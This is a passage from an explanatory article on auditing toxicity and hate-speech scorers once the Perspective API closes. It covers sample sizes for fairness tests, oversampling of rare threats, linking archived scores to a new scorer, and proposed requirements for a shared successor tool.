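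6. **Run functional and paired tests.** Run HateCheck, swap the group names in harmless texts, and use the four-version design for AAE. Include new sentences that no model can have seen in training.
7. **Fix the version and the prompt.** Save the model file or record its dated name, and save the prompt word for word with all settings. A changed prompt makes a new scorer, which needs new error rates. Score some texts more than once to find out whether the answers vary.
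8. **Have outsiders repeat it.** Give people with no stake in the result the definition, the scorer and, if privacy allows, the texts. They should add sentences of their own, since a test designed by the tool's user will miss whatever that person did not think of.

Researchers should decide how to handle disagreement among raters before they see the results. One reasonable choice is to report error rates for texts on which nearly all raters agree, and to report the average score separately for texts that divide them. If group members and other raters disagree about the same texts, the study should report errors against each set of labels, because averaging them would let the larger pool of raters decide the label.

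### How many texts the test needs

Suppose a scorer wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts in standard English and 8% in AAE. A small test could easily miss the difference. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of texts required. With equal numbers in both groups, it reduces to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

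where *n* is the number of harmless texts per group, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false positive rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. For this example,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,055.

The tester therefore needs about 1,055 harmless texts in each dialect. If one in ten sampled texts turns out to be harmful, the tester will need to label about 1,170 per dialect.

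Extra texts in standard English can't fully make up for a shortage in AAE. With only 800 harmless AAE texts, the tester would need about 2,080 in standard English. With fewer than about 640 in AAE, no number of standard English texts would be enough, because the AAE rate alone would be too uncertain. The split that minimises the total, which Singh and colleagues also derive, would be about 1,160 texts in AAE and 930 in standard English. Equal groups are fine here, since they need only 25 more texts, for a total of 2,110.

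Stricter tests need more texts. To show that the gap exceeds a tolerance of one percentage point, the tester must replace the 0.03 in the denominator with 0.02, which raises the requirement to about 2,370 texts per group. Comparing eight groups with a reference group increases the risk of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Dividing the significance level by eight corrects for this but requires about 1,720 texts per group, even with the original 0.03 in the denominator.

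The formula also assumes that the texts are independent. Sentences from the same template are not, so 1,000 of them carry much less information than 1,000 separate comments.

### Finding enough threats

False positives are fairly easy to measure because harmless text is plentiful, but measuring missed threats takes a much larger random sample. By the same formula, telling a false negative rate of 20% from one of 30% takes about 290 threats per group. In Civil Comments, 0.24% of comments are threats, so at that rate a random sample would need about 120,000 comments per group to include that many.

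The practical solution is to oversample comments that look threatening and then correct for the oversampling. In a hypothetical example, a forum has 100,000 comments. A screening tool, such as a word list or a different scorer, flags 1,000 as possible threats. People label 500 of those and 2,000 of the remaining 99,000.

| | Picked out by the screen | All other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 1,000 | 99,000 |
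| Labelled | 500 | 2,000 |
| Threats found | 100 | 1 |
| Comments that each labelled one represents | 2 | 49.5 |
| Estimated threats on the forum | 200 | about 50 |
| Threats found that the new scorer catches | 90 | 0 |

The new scorer seems to catch 90 of 101 threats (89%) without correction, but an estimated 180 of about 250 (72%) with it. The single threat outside the screened comments represents about 50 others, most of them probably phrased indirectly.

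The estimate is also fragile because it depends on that one comment, and a different sample could by chance have contained none or three. The tester should therefore devote a good part of the labelling to comments that the screen did not pick, and search for indirect threats in other ways, such as through users' reports. The scorer under test must not serve as the screen, because every threat it overlooks would then fall into the large group, where labellers would find hardly any of them.

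Threat datasets can supplement the sample but not replace it. ThreatCore, for example, has thousands of threats, but language models wrote most of the implicit ones. Testers will also need threats written by AAE speakers and threats that name different groups, since nobody has published tests using either kind for Perspective or, apparently, for its successors.

### Linking old scores to new ones

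A researcher who has tracked a forum with Perspective since 2020 can't simply continue the series with another scorer in 2027. If the old comments still exist, the best solution is to score all of them again with the new scorer. The whole series then comes from one scorer, so the researcher doesn't have to link the old scores to the new ones.

Linking is necessary when the old texts are gone, or when the comparison is with somebody else's published scores. It requires texts that both tools have scored. Researchers who still have access to Perspective can score a set of texts with both tools before Perspective closes. At one query per second, Perspective can score 10,000 comments in less than three hours.

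Everyone else can use the archive of 5.9 million scored texts from Hartmann and colleagues. It identifies the texts by record number but does not include them, so a user has to download the original datasets, match the records and run the new scorer on them. Some social media posts may no longer be available. Perspective scored 95.7% of the 6.16 million records, and most of the failures are in languages it did not support.

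A simple way to link two scores is to match their ranks. Each score on the new tool is linked to the Perspective score that has the same share of the overlapping texts at or below it. For example, if 2% of these texts have a Perspective identity attack score above 0.7 and 2% have a new score above 0.84, a new score of 0.84 corresponds to a Perspective score of 0.7.

Matching scores by rank makes both tools flag the same number of comments, but not necessarily the same ones. Each could flag 20 comments in 1,000 and have only 12 in common. The match can also fail for particular groups. If Perspective flagged 6% of comments that mention Muslims and the new scorer flags 3%, a forum that often discusses Islam will appear less toxic from the day of the switch. A researcher should check the match separately for each group and dialect, and mark the change of scorer on any graph.

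The overlapping texts should also resemble those in the series. The archive includes nearly two million Civil Comments and about 500,000 tweets from HateDay, a dataset representing one day on Twitter, so some researchers will find a reasonable match. Perspective ignored everything after the first 501 characters, so cutting long texts to that length before running the new scorer will show how much of the difference in scores comes from the later text.

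The archived scores allow researchers to compare a new scorer only with the summer 2026 version of Perspective, whereas a paper from 2020 used an earlier model. RealToxicityPrompts partly fills this gap because it also has public scores from 2020, but the relation between its 2020 and 2026 scores may not hold for other kinds of text.

The archive will still be useful for testing Perspective after the API closes. It covers HateCheck and 89,483 template sentences from Jigsaw's early work on identity terms, so anyone can compare error rates by group at any threshold. But nobody will be able to score a new text or an altered version of an old one, so any counterfactual pair that is not in the archive will stay untested. So will a four-version set of AAE sentences, unless somebody scores it before the end of December.

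Hartmann and colleagues advise using the archive only as a fixed reference for historical comparison. Its nearly six million scored texts would make it easy to train a model to imitate Perspective, but that model would be the copy described in the example above.

### Ten requirements for a shared successor

Researchers can carefully validate a scorer for their own study, but that doesn't give the field a common measure, which is what made Perspective so convenient. Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a shared replacement, each addressing a problem with Perspective.

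| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A permanent, citable version behind every result |
| Validity | A stated construct, and the conditions under which it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Scores that can take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far raters agree |
| Multilinguality | Separate validation for each language |
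| Independence | Open-source tools outside any one company's control, and no tool that grades models it helped to train |
| Transparency | Open model weights, training data and rater instructions |
| Legitimacy | A definition made with the communities affected, with their disagreements preserved |
| Accountability | Continuous outside audits, with a published response to each finding |
| Sustainability | Funding that survives the loss of any one funder |

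They conclude that no available classifier meets both of the first two. That is fair for a shared tool but too strict for a single study. A researcher can download a guard model, write a definition and publish both, which makes the result repeatable and the construct explicit. But studies still lack a common definition and prompt, so two papers could both report "identity attacks measured with Llama Guard 3" and measure different things.

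To be independent, a scorer should not be built on a model related to the one it grades. OpenAI built its moderation model on GPT-4o, according to the company's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, so it may share blind spots with the OpenAI chatbots it grades. The same concern applies to grading Llama models with Llama Guard.

Contextuality is the requirement most likely to reduce errors on identity text, but it also poses the greatest privacy risk. A scorer can't distinguish a reclaimed slur from an attack without some information about the author. Supplying that information means recording that a person is gay or Black next to what they wrote, and a leak would expose the people the tool is supposed to protect. Transparency adds to the risk because it calls for publishing the raters' demographics. An author could also falsely claim to belong to a group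 to pass off an attack as reclamation.

Hartmann and colleagues call privacy an unsolved constraint. They handled it in their own archive by leaving out the texts, but once a post disappears from its original source, nobody can check its score. A partial compromise would be to let approved auditors see the sensitive data on a secure computer and publish only error rates. That protects people better, but it limits outside checks to approved auditors.

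Parts of the governance already exist elsewhere. The lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for testing language models, gives every test a version number that goes up whenever a change affects results. Instead of closing, Dynabench, a testing platform that began inside Meta, moved in 2022 to MLCommons, a non-profit consortium. Hartmann and colleagues want three academic associations to set up a permanent working group, and they ask Jigsaw to hand over its models and rater guidelines.

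Nobody has found a lasting way to pay for it. Research grants usually end long before a tool does, and the authors don't estimate the cost. Labelling alone would cost a considerable amount. The comparison of 5% with 8% needs 2,110 harmless texts, each judged by five raters, which makes 10,550 judgements for one sub-score and one pair of groups. Repeating it in each of Perspective's 18 languages would take about 190,000 judgements, and the maintainers would have to repeat much of this work as slurs and slang change.
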